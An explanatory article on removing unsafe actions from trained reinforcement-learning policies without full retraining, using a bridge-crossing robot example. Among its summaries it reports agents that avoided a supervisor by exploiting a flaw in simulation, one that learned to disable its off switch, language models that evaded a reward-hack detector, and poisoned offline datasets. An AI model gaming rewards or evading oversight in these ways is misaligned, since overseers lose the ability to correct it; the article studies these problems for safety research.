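# Removing Unsafe Actions from Trained Reinforcement-Learning Policies Without Full Retraining

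## What does it mean for an agent to unlearn an unsafe action?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback. Training can leave the agent with an unsafe habit, meaning that in certain situations it takes an action it should not. Unlearning that action means changing the trained agent to remove the habit while keeping its other skills, without repeating the whole training. The methods come from research on data deletion, safe reinforcement learning and the repair of faulty controllers, and "unlearning" does not mean the same thing in all of these fields.

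### The basic vocabulary

An agent could be a warehouse robot that carries parcels to shelves. At each step, the robot is in a *state* (its position, load and sensor readings) and takes an *action* (forward, left, right or wait). The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, a number such as 10 for a delivered parcel. One action taken in one state is a *state-action pair*, the smallest unit of behaviour that can be called unsafe. A run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*.

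The agent's aim is a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Return and immediate reward can favour different actions. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that provides wireless coverage and is low on battery. Hovering over a crowd earns more now, but flying off to recharge earns more over the whole mission. Discounting also favours earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the reward doesn't penalise crossing a pedestrian walkway, a difference of that size can be enough to teach a robot to take a shortcut across it.

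The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It may output a single action or a probability for each action. The *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will cross the walkway whenever crossing has the highest one.

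Most algorithms estimate these values before an episode ends by *bootstrapping*, which means estimating the value of a state from the estimated values of the states that follow it. After each move, the algorithm shifts Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ is the new state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 10 for a delivery. The last move before the shelf has a Q-value of 10. The move before it earns no reward but leads to a state worth 10, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the move before that is worth 8.1. Because each value depends on the next, an error near the shelf distorts the values further back.

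Many algorithms use two networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how good those actions are. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains that the critic's error signal guides the actor's updates. If the actor turns the robot left at the walkway, the critic's estimate of that turn determines whether the actor will turn left more or less often.

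Agents also differ in where their experience comes from. *TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates *online* learning with a car that accelerates at a red light, receives a negative reward and adjusts its policy. A hospital cannot try out treatments on patients in this way, so it would use *offline* learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of past records.

### What makes a state-action pair unsafe

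Sometimes an action is unsafe because a rule forbids it, and the rule may be newer than the policy. *When Cooperation Must Change* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes web servers that learn to share storage, so that one server fetches a file from its neighbour instead of keeping a copy. If the operator later bans sharing that class of content across an administrative boundary, the learned behaviour breaks the new rule.

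Rules can also cover a sequence of actions, such as one robot blocking a door and another passing through within k steps, which no single state-action pair can describe. Wu and colleagues write such a pattern as a logical formula and run a small monitor that tracks how much of it has occurred. They add the monitor's reading to the state, so the final step becomes an ordinary state-action pair that is unsafe only if the earlier steps have happened.

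Other actions are unsafe because of where they lead. *SafeAdapt* (2026) divides states into safe and unsafe, and labels a state-action pair unsafe if the action has any chance, however small, of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A safe policy picks a safe action in every state where an unsafe one is available. Because the definition covers only the next step, an action that makes a collision unavoidable five steps later counts as safe unless the designer has marked the states in between as unsafe.

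The third approach gives each pair a *cost* as well as a reward, for instance 1 for entering the walkway and 0 for anything else. In *Safe-RULE*, Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026) call a policy safe if its expected discounted cost is at most a threshold κ (kappa). Safety is then a property of the whole policy, so a safe policy may still take a costly action occasionally. The cost labels must also be accurate. In the data-poisoning attacks that Jiang and colleagues simulate, an adversary adds dangerous trajectories to an offline dataset, up to 5 or 15 per cent of the whole. The adversary labels them with zero cost and a high reward, so the learning algorithm treats the most dangerous examples as the best ones.

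### The retraining standard

Machine unlearning grew largely out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, but a model trained on that data may still be influenced by it after the files are gone. The usual standard is therefore that, after unlearning, the model should behave as if it had never seen the deleted data. Retraining from scratch without that data meets the standard by construction, so researchers judge faster methods by how close their results come to the retrained model.

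Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a definition. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different policies, and the comparison has to be between distributions. For a learning algorithm A, an unlearning procedure U is exact if

U(A(z₁, …, z_T), z_t, z′) has the same distribution as A(z₁, …, z_{t−1}, z′, z_{t+1}, …, z_T).

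In exact unlearning, a neutral dummy replaces the user's episode to be deleted, and every possible result must be as likely after unlearning as after retraining. Approximate unlearning only requires the result to be close enough. It usually takes less computation, but Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that it is hard to say how close the result must be to protect anyone's privacy.

Their own procedure is expected to take ρ√(ln T) times as much computation as retraining, where T is the number of episodes and ρ is a stability parameter that the designer sets. For a million episodes and ρ = 0.01, that is about 4 per cent. A smaller ρ saves more computation but increases a term in the bound on the reward that the agent forgoes while it learns, and they prove that some penalty of this kind is unavoidable. The guarantee covers problems small enough for a table of states and actions, and the procedure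 relies on statistics that the learner stored during training. It therefore offers little for a neural-network policy trained in the ordinary way.

### Four goals under one name

Papers in this field use "unlearning" for four different goals, not counting work that uses reinforcement learning to make language models forget.

*Data removal* is the retraining standard itself, under which the policy should match one trained without certain data. Gong and colleagues adopt this aim for offline agents, but they treat forgetting a trajectory as performing worse in the states it contains, and they lower the Q-values there. A policy retrained without the trajectory might still perform well in those states, so the method can meet its own criterion without achieving the stated aim.

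*Environment forgetting* aims to make an agent perform poorly in one chosen environment and as well as before in all the others. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Reinforcement Unlearning* and acknowledge that it may depart from the retraining standard. In a grid-world navigation task, one of their methods raised the average number of steps in the target environment from 19.34 to 55.8 and cut the reward from −44 to −273.5, which they count as success. This goal makes sense for an owner who does not want an agent's behaviour to reveal the layout of a private building.

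*Action removal* means that the agent stops choosing a given action in given states and otherwise behaves as it did before. *VLA-Forget* (2026) illustrates this with a robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions. Before the edit, one instruction sent the robot towards a restricted region near a person's hand. The edit suppressed that movement, and the robot still handled other objects normally under a safe instruction. Wu and colleagues require the probability of the forbidden behaviour to fall below a small tolerance in the worst context tested, and the return in unrelated situations to drop by no more than a set amount. Checking these conditions does not require a retrained policy for comparison.

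Both conditions matter, as their simulation of robots in a narrow passage shows. A filter that intercepted the forbidden manoeuvre lowered its worst-case probability from 0.755 to 0.341, but the return fell from 47.5 to 29.6. Their own method, CARVE, reached 0.340 with a return of 158.2. That return is more than three times the original, which suggests that the starting policy was far from fully trained, so some of the gain may come from extra practice. With CARVE, the manoeuvre still occurred about a third of the time in the worst context.

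Jiang and colleagues aim for *cost reduction*. They start with a policy that poisoned data has pushed over its cost threshold, κ, and look for a new policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost on the clean data under κ.

Suppose developers trained the warehouse robot offline on logs from many sites, and at one site it crosses the pedestrian walkway on half of its deliveries. The site counts a cost of 1 for each crossing or other near miss and allows an average cost of 0.1 per delivery. We ignore discounting for simplicity. A robot retrained without that site's logs would still cross on half of its deliveries, because it would learn the same kind of shortcut from the other logs. Four possible outcomes of an unlearning attempt would score as follows.

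| What the robot does afterwards | Data removal | Environment forgetting | Action removal | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses on half of its deliveries, like the retrained robot | Met | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Wanders at random, often onto the walkway, and seldom delivers | Failed | Met | Failed | Failed |
| Never crosses, but goes through a loading dock with 0.3 near misses per delivery | Failed | Failed | Met | Failed |
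| Crosses on one delivery in twenty, at a cost of 0.05 per delivery | Failed | Failed | Failed | Met |

Experimental results support the top row. Ye and colleagues retrained agents from scratch without the environment to be unlearned, and performance there hardly changed in any of their three main tasks. The agents had learned in other environments to avoid obstacles and head for the target, and those skills carried over. Likewise, an unsafe shortcut can remain after a perfect deletion if the agent could also learn it from the remaining data.

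Ye and colleagues expect an agent to behave randomly in an environment it has successfully forgotten, but a robot moving randomly beside a walkway is no safer than one that crosses it on purpose. Action removal and cost reduction are the safety goals because they constrain what the agent does to the people around it, but they can conflict. A cost limit applies to an average, so it allows occasional crossings, which makes it the wrong measure if a single crossing could kill someone. A ban on crossing does not specify what the robot should do instead.

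### Why developers avoid full retraining

The most obvious reason to avoid full retraining is computing time. Jiang and colleagues trained each of their clean reference policies for 10 million steps, compared with 5,000 steps for unlearning. Gong and colleagues report that their method takes about 1.5 per cent as long as retraining, and Wu and colleagues report that CARVE is roughly 102 to 585 times faster than the original training. These are the developers' own figures from simulated benchmarks.

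Often the materials for retraining no longer exist. The environment may have become inaccessible, and Ye and colleagues suggest keeping stored samples labelled by their source for this case. Jiang and colleagues design their method for developers who cannot return to the original environment. Where the environment is still available, retraining in it brings back the hazards of trial and error. Bista notes that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world.

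Jiang and colleagues caution that continuing to train the existing policy on clean data alone is not guaranteed to remove the poisoned behaviour, because the policy has already learned it and the clean data may contain nothing that contradicts it.

Retraining is also hard to use as a standard, because directly checking that a policy matches its retrained counterpart requires training that counterpart, which unlearning was meant to avoid. An auditor can, however, test the safety goals on the edited policy alone, by looking for the forbidden action or adding up the safety cost.

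### Unlearning and training safely from the start

Another line of research tries to prevent agents from learning unsafe actions. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) restricts both the policy that gathers experience and the value updates to a set of safe states, although in practice the method allows a small probability of leaving the set. The designer has to know which states are safe before training begins.

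Unlearning addresses problems that come to light after training, such as a changed rule, a poisoned dataset or a habit that someone notices only in operation. Wu and colleagues argue that some unlearning requests cannot be handled during training. When a team shares one reward, that reward reinforces bad conventions along with useful cooperation, and it is difficult to stop reinforcing one without harming the other.

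The two approaches also start from different policies. An agent that never went near the walkway in training has collected no reward for crossing it. The agent that needs correcting has learned a high Q-value for the crossing, and bootstrapping has spread that value into its estimates for the states leading up to the walkway.

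## Why is changing one state-action pair not enough?

Editing only the unsafe state-action pair doesn't change the high values that bootstrapping has given to the actions leading up to it. A small example shows the consequences.

### The bridge example

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot and receives a reward of 10 when it reaches its goal. All other rewards are zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the depot, the robot can take a long road that reaches the goal in three moves, or a short road that reaches a weak bridge in one move. At the bridge, it can cross, which is the unsafe action, or take a detour. Crossing gets it from the depot to the goal in two moves total, and the detour takes four.

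| Route | Moves to the goal | Return from the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Short road, then cross | 2 | 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 |
| Long road | 3 | 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 |
| Short road, then detour | 4 | 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 |

The robot makes two decisions, so four Q-values describe its behaviour. At the depot, the short road has a Q-value of 9.0 and the long road 8.1. At the bridge, crossing has a Q-value of 10 because the goal is one move away, and the detour has 8.1 because the goal is three moves away. A *greedy* agent, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, takes the short road and crosses the bridge.

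### Forbidding the crossing

Suppose a developer removes crossing from the robot's options at the bridge and changes nothing else. The Q-value of the short road is still 9.0, so the robot drives to the bridge, takes the detour and earns 7.29. This is the worst of the three routes.

The short road's Q-value of 9.0 is out of date. It was calculated as 0.9 × 10, when the best action at the bridge was worth 10, but the best remaining action there is worth 8.1. A single *Bellman backup*, which recomputes a Q-value from the reward and the value of the next state, lowers the short road's Q-value to 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The robot then takes the long road and earns 8.1.

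The local edit therefore lowered the return by 1.71. No method can avoid 0.9 of that loss, because the best safe route earns 0.9 less than the unsafe one. The other 0.81 is the gap between the long road and the detour, and one backup recovers it. To separate the two losses, an experiment has to report the return of the best safe policy as well as the drop in return after unlearning.

Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Selective Amnesia*, found the same problem in agents that store their Q-values in a table. They remove the influence of an observation, such as a flag recording whether the agent has collected a token, rather than of an action. Their method first overwrites the Q-value that the observation affected, but they note that this is not enough, because the old value has already been used to compute the values of earlier state-action pairs. The method therefore works backward through each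 recorded trajectory and recomputes each earlier value from the corrected value that follows it. A final pass lets each state use its best available action.

In the bridge example, if the developer lowers the value of crossing to 8.0, the backward walk sets the value of the short road to 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.2. The last pass raises it to 7.29 because the detour is now the better choice at the bridge.

Yang and colleagues compared the result with policies retrained without the observation. The two chose the same actions throughout a six-position chain and a 3×3 grid. In CliffWalking, a standard grid task with a cliff along one edge, they agreed on an average of 85.76 per cent of test observations across ten policies. Working backwards therefore did not always reproduce retraining, even in a small table.

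More training does not necessarily perform the missing backup. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose actions a supervisor or filter can replace before they take effect. Q-learning, the algorithm behind the update rule in the previous section, bootstraps from the highest Q-value in the next state, even if that value belongs to a blocked action. If a filter turns every attempted crossing into a detour, the robot never crosses, so it never collects evidence against the old value of 10. The short road's value stays at 9.0, and the robot earns 7.29 however long it trains.

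Another algorithm, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa, bootstraps from the action actually taken. It would value the short road at 7.29 and send the robot down the long road. But at the bridge, it would still rank crossing first, because it accounts for blocks in later steps but not in the current one.

Their experiments show both patterns. In one task, the agent could work in a simulation or in reality. If its policy would exploit a flaw in the reward, a supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning learned to choose the real task and the exploit, and the supervisor stopped it. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there.

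Carrying the effect of a blocked action back to earlier states is therefore not always desirable, because it teaches the agent to avoid places where its actions get blocked. The developer wants this at a weak bridge, but in another test Empirical Sarsa learned to disable its own off switch.

### Penalising the crossing

Instead of deleting the crossing, the developer could subtract a penalty p from its reward and let all the Q-values converge. Crossing is then worth 10 − p. The detour is worth 8.1, so the robot prefers it at the bridge once p exceeds 1.9. At the depot, the short road is worth 0.9 × (10 − p) as long as crossing is the best action at the bridge. The long road is worth 8.1, so the robot prefers it once p exceeds 1.

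When p = 1.5, crossing is worth 8.5, the short road 7.65 and the long road 8.1. The robot always leaves the depot by the long road, so a tester who watches a thousand deliveries sees no crossing. But if a road closure or a new starting point puts the robot at the bridge, it crosses, because 8.5 is more than 8.1.

A penalty between 1 and 1.9 achieves *suppression*, meaning that the behaviour no longer appears in ordinary use. *Removal* means that it no longer appears in any state, even after further training. The two thresholds differ because the robot has a better alternative at the depot than at the bridge, so a smaller penalty is enough at the depot.

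Published definitions of a safe policy differ on whether unvisited states count. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) adjust rewards to steer an agent away from forbidden actions, and check for those actions only in states the policy visits. With p = 1.5, the robot passes this check but fails under the definition in *SafeAdapt*, which also covers unvisited states.

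*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines two standards of safety. A controller can be safe when it starts from one particular point, or when it starts from any point where failure is still avoidable. The robot is safe when it starts from the depot but not when it starts from the bridge.

The change also has to last through further training, which a penalty above 1.9 does not guarantee. Suppose the developer lowers the stored Q-value of crossing by 2, to 8.0, and leaves the reward unchanged. The detour's value is now higher by 0.1. If the robot keeps learning and tries the crossing once while exploring, an update that moves the value a tenth of the way back towards 10 raises it to 8.2, and the robot prefers crossing again. If the developer lowered the value by 6.5 instead, this would happen after the twelfth crossing.

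Adding the penalty to the reward prevents the relapse as long as the penalty stays there. Yang and colleagues object that this changes the environment, whereas unlearning aims to change the policy and leave the environment intact. The objection matters in practice if the developer does not control the reward that the agent will learn from next.

### How large the penalty has to be

The right penalty depends on the rest of the problem as well as on the unsafe action. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every move has a reward of −1, an unsafe state is one move away and the goal is two moves away. Avoiding the unsafe state becomes the best policy only if the penalty for entering it exceeds 2, because with a smaller penalty the agent loses less reward by entering the unsafe state than by going to the goal.

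For tasks that end when the agent enters an unsafe state, they prove that any penalty larger than the following is enough, provided it also exceeds the worst ordinary reward:

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards. D is the longest expected time to finish the task, and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. In the example this gives 1 × 2 / 1 = 2. When chance interferes with the agent's moves, C shrinks and the required penalty grows. In a grid with a lava square, where a random action replaced the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning.

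Massiani and colleagues reach a more reassuring result for deterministic systems where failure happens within a fixed time once it becomes unavoidable. Above some finite penalty, every optimal controller avoids failure from every state where that is possible, and raising the penalty further does not reduce the return. Likewise, in the bridge example, the best action at the bridge is worth 8.1 for any p above 1.9.

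However, the threshold can be high. It grows exponentially with the delay between the point of no return and the failure, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. In one of their examples, a robot can drive off a shelf, and their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 13.7 if it lasts two.

The threshold also depends on rewards unrelated to the failure. In a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, any penalty above zero was enough when only the target state earned a reward. When the satellite also earned a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111. A penalty copied from one task to another may therefore be far too low.

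Their proof also assumes exact values for every state. Massiani and colleagues warn that it fails when a neural network represents the values, because changing the values of unsafe states can then also change those of safe ones. A later section discusses this problem.

### Agents that choose by probability

A greedy agent switches abruptly at p = 1.9, but many trained policies assign a probability to each action. A common rule, *softmax*, makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is a temperature that sets how random the choice is. With T = 1, the probability of crossing at the bridge is

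P(cross) = 1 / (1 + e^(p − 1.9))

Without a penalty, the softmax agent crosses 87 per cent of the time. At p = 1.9, where the greedy agent switches actions, the softmax agent still crosses half the time. Reducing the probability of crossing to 1 per cent takes a penalty of about 6.5.

| Penalty p | Greedy agent at the depot | Greedy agent at the bridge | Softmax agent at the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
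| 0 | Short road | Crosses | Crosses 87% of the time |
| 0.5 | Short road | Crosses | Crosses 80% of the time |
| 1.5 | Long road | Crosses | Crosses 60% of the time |
| 2.5 | Long road | Detours | Crosses 35% of the time |
| 6.5 | Long road | Detours | Crosses 1% of the time |

Under softmax, a finite penalty cannot remove the action completely, because its probability never reaches zero. Lowering the temperature reduces the penalty needed to make the action rare. At T = 0.1, a penalty of about 2.4 is enough to bring the probability down to 1 per cent, but the lower temperature also makes the agent less random in every other state. Whether 1 per cent is tolerable depends on the cost budget, and a later section works through the example with one.

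Again, the robot looks safer when measured from the depot than from the bridge. At T = 1 and p = 6.5, the softmax robot takes the short road on about 30 per cent of its trips and crosses the bridge on about 0.3 per cent of all deliveries. A robot that started at the bridge would cross it more than three times as often.

### A changed policy visits different states

All of these results occur because values propagate backwards from an action to the choices that lead to it, and because a policy that chooses differently reaches different states.

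Banihashem and colleagues show that a designer can treat every state separately if the agent's actions don't influence which state comes next, as when a website picks an advert for each of a series of unrelated visitors. In each state, the designer only has to lower the rewards of competing actions and raise the reward of the best permitted one. When actions do influence the next state, finding the smallest adequate change to the rewards is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Finding a good approximation is also NP-hard.

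In one of their simulations, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on squares at the edge of a cliff. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 20, and all other moves gave −1. One method worked state by state, choosing the permitted action whose Q-value under the original policy was closest to the best available. The agent moved back and forth between its starting square and the one below it and never reached the goal. This was probably because those Q-values were calculated as if the agent would return to its old route after a single deviation, much as the 9.0 in the bridge example was calculated as if crossing were still possible. A method that steered the agent towards the best permitted policy as a whole led it to the goal by a longer path.

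Sometimes the repair must change an earlier state-action pair instead of the unsafe one. If the bridge had no detour, a robot already there could only cross or stand still, so the repair would have to happen at the depot. *VESPA* (2026) repairs policies after a formal check finds a violation. Because recovery is impossible at the violation itself, it traces back through the recorded actions to earlier states. The designer sets how many steps to go back. A failure to reach the goal needs a much longer trace than a collision, because the mistake could be at any earlier step.

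Changing the route can also undo behaviour that the edit never touched. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) illustrates this with two states. A policy has learned to act well in the second state, and further training starts it in the first. Because the policy uses the same parameters for both states, learning in the first destroys the skill in the second before the agent returns to practise it. A bridge robot with a neural network runs a similar risk. Once it takes the long road, it stops visiting the bridge, so continued training could erode its preference for the detour, and the change would not show in its deliveries.

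## How can an unsafe action be made less attractive to a trained agent?

If the agent can still act in a real or simulated environment, a developer can change what it experiences there or the values it has stored, then train it further to change its behaviour. Some methods lower the reward for one action, while others lower the value of a whole environment, the value of one recorded route, or single entries in a table of Q-values.

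### Training on with a penalty

The simplest method is to keep training the agent and subtract a penalty from its reward each time it takes the unsafe action. If the penalty for the greedy bridge robot is 6.5 and each update moves a Q-value a tenth of the way to its new target, the robot crosses four more times before the value of crossing falls from 10 to 7.76, below the detour's 8.1. It then makes six deliveries by the detour while the short road's value falls, and takes the long road from the eleventh delivery on.

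The robot has to repeat the unsafe action to learn from the penalty, so this training should take place in a simulator if a single crossing could kill someone. The robot also stops learning about the crossing as soon as the detour looks better, so its estimate of the crossing's value stays at 7.76, far above the true value of 3.5. If the developer later removes the penalty and the robot explores, two crossings are enough to bring the habit back.

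One way to choose the penalty is to work from the range of ordinary rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap that costs the agent C at every later step. Suppose an unsafe action leads into the trap within H steps. At best, the agent earns the highest reward, r_max, until then. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe action always wins if

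C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, C has to exceed 1.1 if the trap is one step away, 6.9 if it is five steps away and 72 if it is twenty.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty while it trains. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far. When it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest, or with the lowest ordinary reward if that is lower. For the bridge robot, whose values run from 0 to 10, the replacement reward would be −10. The developer still has to know which states are unsafe.

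A developer can also penalise only the behaviour they can detect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), language models earned reward for a trick as well as for the intended task, and a detector caught some forms of the trick. Penalising the detected cases led the models to often use forms that the detector missed. A warehouse robot that loses reward whenever a camera detects it on the walkway could likewise learn to cross outside the camera's view. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), by contrast, language models had to edit a file to cheat, and comparing the file before and after revealed every edit. Larger penalties cut the rate of cheating on two sets of programming problems outside the training task, from 0.38 to 0.15 on one and from 0.14 to 0.03 on the other.

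When the developer can't list the faulty cases, people can help find them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) asks people to compare trajectories from the trained policy with trajectories from a trusted reference policy. The method then corrects the reward only for transitions where it was wrongly high. In benchmark tasks where agents exploit flawed rewards, this worked substantially better than learning a whole new reward function from people's comparisons.

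### Why a strong habit is slow to undo

Many agents have no table of Q-values for a penalty to correct. They store a numerical preference for each action and turn the preferences into probabilities with softmax. *Policy gradient* methods train such agents by shifting the preferences in the direction that raises the expected return. With two actions, one update changes the preference for the first by

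η × P₁ × P₂ × (Q₁ − Q₂)

and the preference for the other by the same amount in the opposite direction. Here η (eta) is the learning rate and P₁ and P₂ are the current probabilities. The product P₁ × P₂ is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and about 0.01 when it picks one action 99 per cent of the time. The same difference in value therefore moves a 99 per cent habit about 25 times more slowly.

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives that each time the agent tries an action, the change to that action's preference is proportional to one minus its probability. Each penalised crossing therefore barely changes the preferences of a robot that nearly always crosses. Trying the detour would change them much more, but the robot does so on only one visit in a hundred.

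*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) gives a lower bound on the number of updates needed to undo a learned preference. In a single state with two actions, a learner makes n policy-gradient updates while the first action is worth 1 and the second 0. The values then swap. With a constant learning rate, the learner needs at least n more updates before the first action is no more likely than it was at the start. Updates shrink as the policy approaches certainty, so the first updates after the swap are the smallest.

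The proof assumes that two sets of parameters that give the same policy also give the same gradient, which rules out large neural networks with many redundant parameters. The theorem also covers only a swap of equal size, whereas a developer can choose a larger penalty. Suppose the bridge robot starts undecided, with η = 0.1 and exact Q-values. The gap of 1.9 in favour of crossing brings it to a 99 per cent habit in about 285 updates. A penalty then reverses the habit at a speed that depends on its size:

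| Penalty p | Gap in favour of the detour | Updates until it crosses half the time | Updates until it crosses 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 3.8 | 1.9 | 285 | 570 |
| 6.5 | 4.6 | 120 | 235 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 70 | 135 |

The penalty of 3.8 matches the theorem's case because it creates an equal and opposite gap. Even then, returning to the starting point only makes the robot undecided again, and reaching 1 per cent takes twice as long.

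Learning rates usually fall during training, which lengthens the delay. Laroche and Tachet des Combes show that if the rate at update t falls in proportion to 1/√t, undoing n updates takes at least 3n − 4√n + 1 more updates. A preference learned over 10,000 updates would therefore take at least 29,601 more to undo.

The number of visits matters too, because an agent that learns from its own experience makes few updates in states it seldom reaches. With a penalty of 6.5 and a robot that still crosses on 99 per cent of its visits to the bridge, the short road is worth about 3.2 and the long road 8.1. The robot soon learns to avoid the short road and then rarely reaches the bridge, so crossings become rare before it has learned to detour there. Starting some training episodes at the bridge would let it keep learning there.

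The delay can also build up along a chain of decisions, when the right choice in one state depends on the choices that follow. Laroche and Tachet des Combes construct a case in which the agent's choice in each state can change only after its choice in the next state has. Policy gradient then needs at least 2^(S−1) updates for S states, or 512 for ten. They concede that the construction needs unrealistically large rewards and exaggerates the problem. In their experiments, though, policy gradient still took much longer than the alternatives to learn to walk to the end of a chain of states that the agent could leave early for a smaller reward.

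One alternative raises the preference for whichever action currently has the highest Q-value, however small its lead. With this *cross-entropy* update, the number of steps needed to undo n earlier ones grows only with the logarithm of n. At η = 0.1, undoing 285 steps takes at most 42. However, the update is sensitive to errors in the Q-values, because a tiny mistaken lead counts as much as a large real one. In randomly generated tasks with strong chance effects, the cross-entropy updates performed worst unless the learner also drew heavily on experience from a separate exploring policy. All of these experiments used small tables of states, and tests with neural networks were left to future work.

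### The same action in other places

A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so a penalty on crossing one weak bridge can make the robot less likely to cross sound ones. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem in agents that can attempt impossible actions. An agent may try to descend in a corridor that has no stairs, and training then lowers the probability of descending, so the agent hardly ever descends when it reaches a staircase.

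They prove that the probability of the action in an unvisited state where it would be useful is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions. K adds up over the updates, and it grows faster the more the network's features for that state resemble those for the visited ones. With K = 3, the action keeps at most 5 per cent of its initial probability. In their networks, the correlation between the features of such states stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 throughout training. Actions that are rarely useful are suppressed most, because they are the wrong choice for most of the training.

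The theorem describes an agent that starts with equal probabilities and whose preferences are linear in its features, so it doesn't predict how much a trained robot would lose. It does suggest training the network to predict which actions are valid in each state. Zabounidis and colleagues did this, and it cut the correlation from about 0.8 to about 0.4. A bridge robot would need similar training to distinguish weak bridges from sound ones before a penalty could apply only to the weak ones.

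### Reversing the reward

Ye and colleagues reject one alternative to choosing a penalty, which is to reverse the sign of every reward in the environment where the agent misbehaves. They argue that the agent's decisions depend on the whole reward structure, so reversing part of it risks damaging behaviour in the other environments too.

The bridge example supports a related objection to reversing rewards. If arriving at the goal earns −10 instead of 10, every route to the goal has a negative value, and discounting makes later losses smaller. At the bridge, crossing is worth −10 and the detour −8.1, so the robot takes the short road and then the detour, its slowest option. If it can stand still, it never delivers the parcel. It avoids the crossing only because crossing delivers the parcel sooner. Reversal also leaves a reward of zero unchanged, so it adds no direct penalty to an unsafe move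 that earns nothing by itself, such as turning onto a walkway.

Ye and colleagues did not test reward reversal, but one of their retraining baselines reversed the sign of the learning loss for samples from the environment to be forgotten. The agent still did well in the other environments, so reward reversal may do less harm there than they expect, at least when the agent trains on those environments at the same time.

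### Lowering the value of a whole environment

The method that Ye and colleagues call *decremental* works in two stages. The agent explores the environment to be forgotten by choosing its actions at random, and it records each state, action, reward and next state. A trained policy would reach its target too quickly to provide enough samples. The developer then fine-tunes the agent on these samples to minimise a loss that is the sum of two terms:

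- *Forgetting*: the average of maxₐ |Q′(s, a)| over states in the environment to be forgotten
- *Retention*: the average of maxₐ |Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a)| over states in the other environments

Q stands for the values before unlearning and Q′ for the values after. The retention term can't cover every state, so the method uses a sample of states from the other environments.

The forgetting term takes the Q-value furthest from zero in each state and pushes it towards zero. At the bridge, that is the value of 10 for crossing. Once crossing has fallen to 8.1, the term pushes crossing and the detour down together, so they end up roughly tied and small errors in the network determine which one the agent picks. In a state where all the values are negative, the worst action's value is furthest from zero, so the term raises it towards the others. Either way, the agent loses its ranking of the actions,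 which fits the random behaviour that Ye and colleagues expect from an agent that has forgotten.

The retention term can work against safety. If a developer applied the forgetting term to the bridge alone, the retention term would hold the short road at its outdated value of 9.0. The robot would keep driving to the bridge and, if the tie broke evenly, cross it on half of its visits.

This method produced the grid-world result in the first section, where the agent needed almost three times as many steps after unlearning, averaged over 100 repetitions. Performance also fell in a simulated household and a three-dimensional maze. In a film recommendation task, where each user counts as an environment, accuracy for the forgotten user dropped from 92.07 to 68.63 per cent. Unlearning one grid out of twenty took 18.80 seconds, compared with 198.62 seconds for retraining without it.

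### Training in a falsified environment

Ye and colleagues' other method, *environment poisoning*, changes the environment, for example by adding obstacles or moving the target, and leaves the loss unchanged. After the agent acts, it observes and learns from a false next state instead of the true one.

A second learning program decides how to falsify the environment, and each round has four steps:

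1. The program selects a change to the transitions, usually the one it currently values most and sometimes a random one.
2. The agent trains in the altered environment and arrives at a new policy.
3. The program receives a reward made up of two parts. One measures how far the agent's policy has moved in the altered environment, and the other is the reward that the agent earns in the other environments.
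4. The program updates its strategy and begins the next round.

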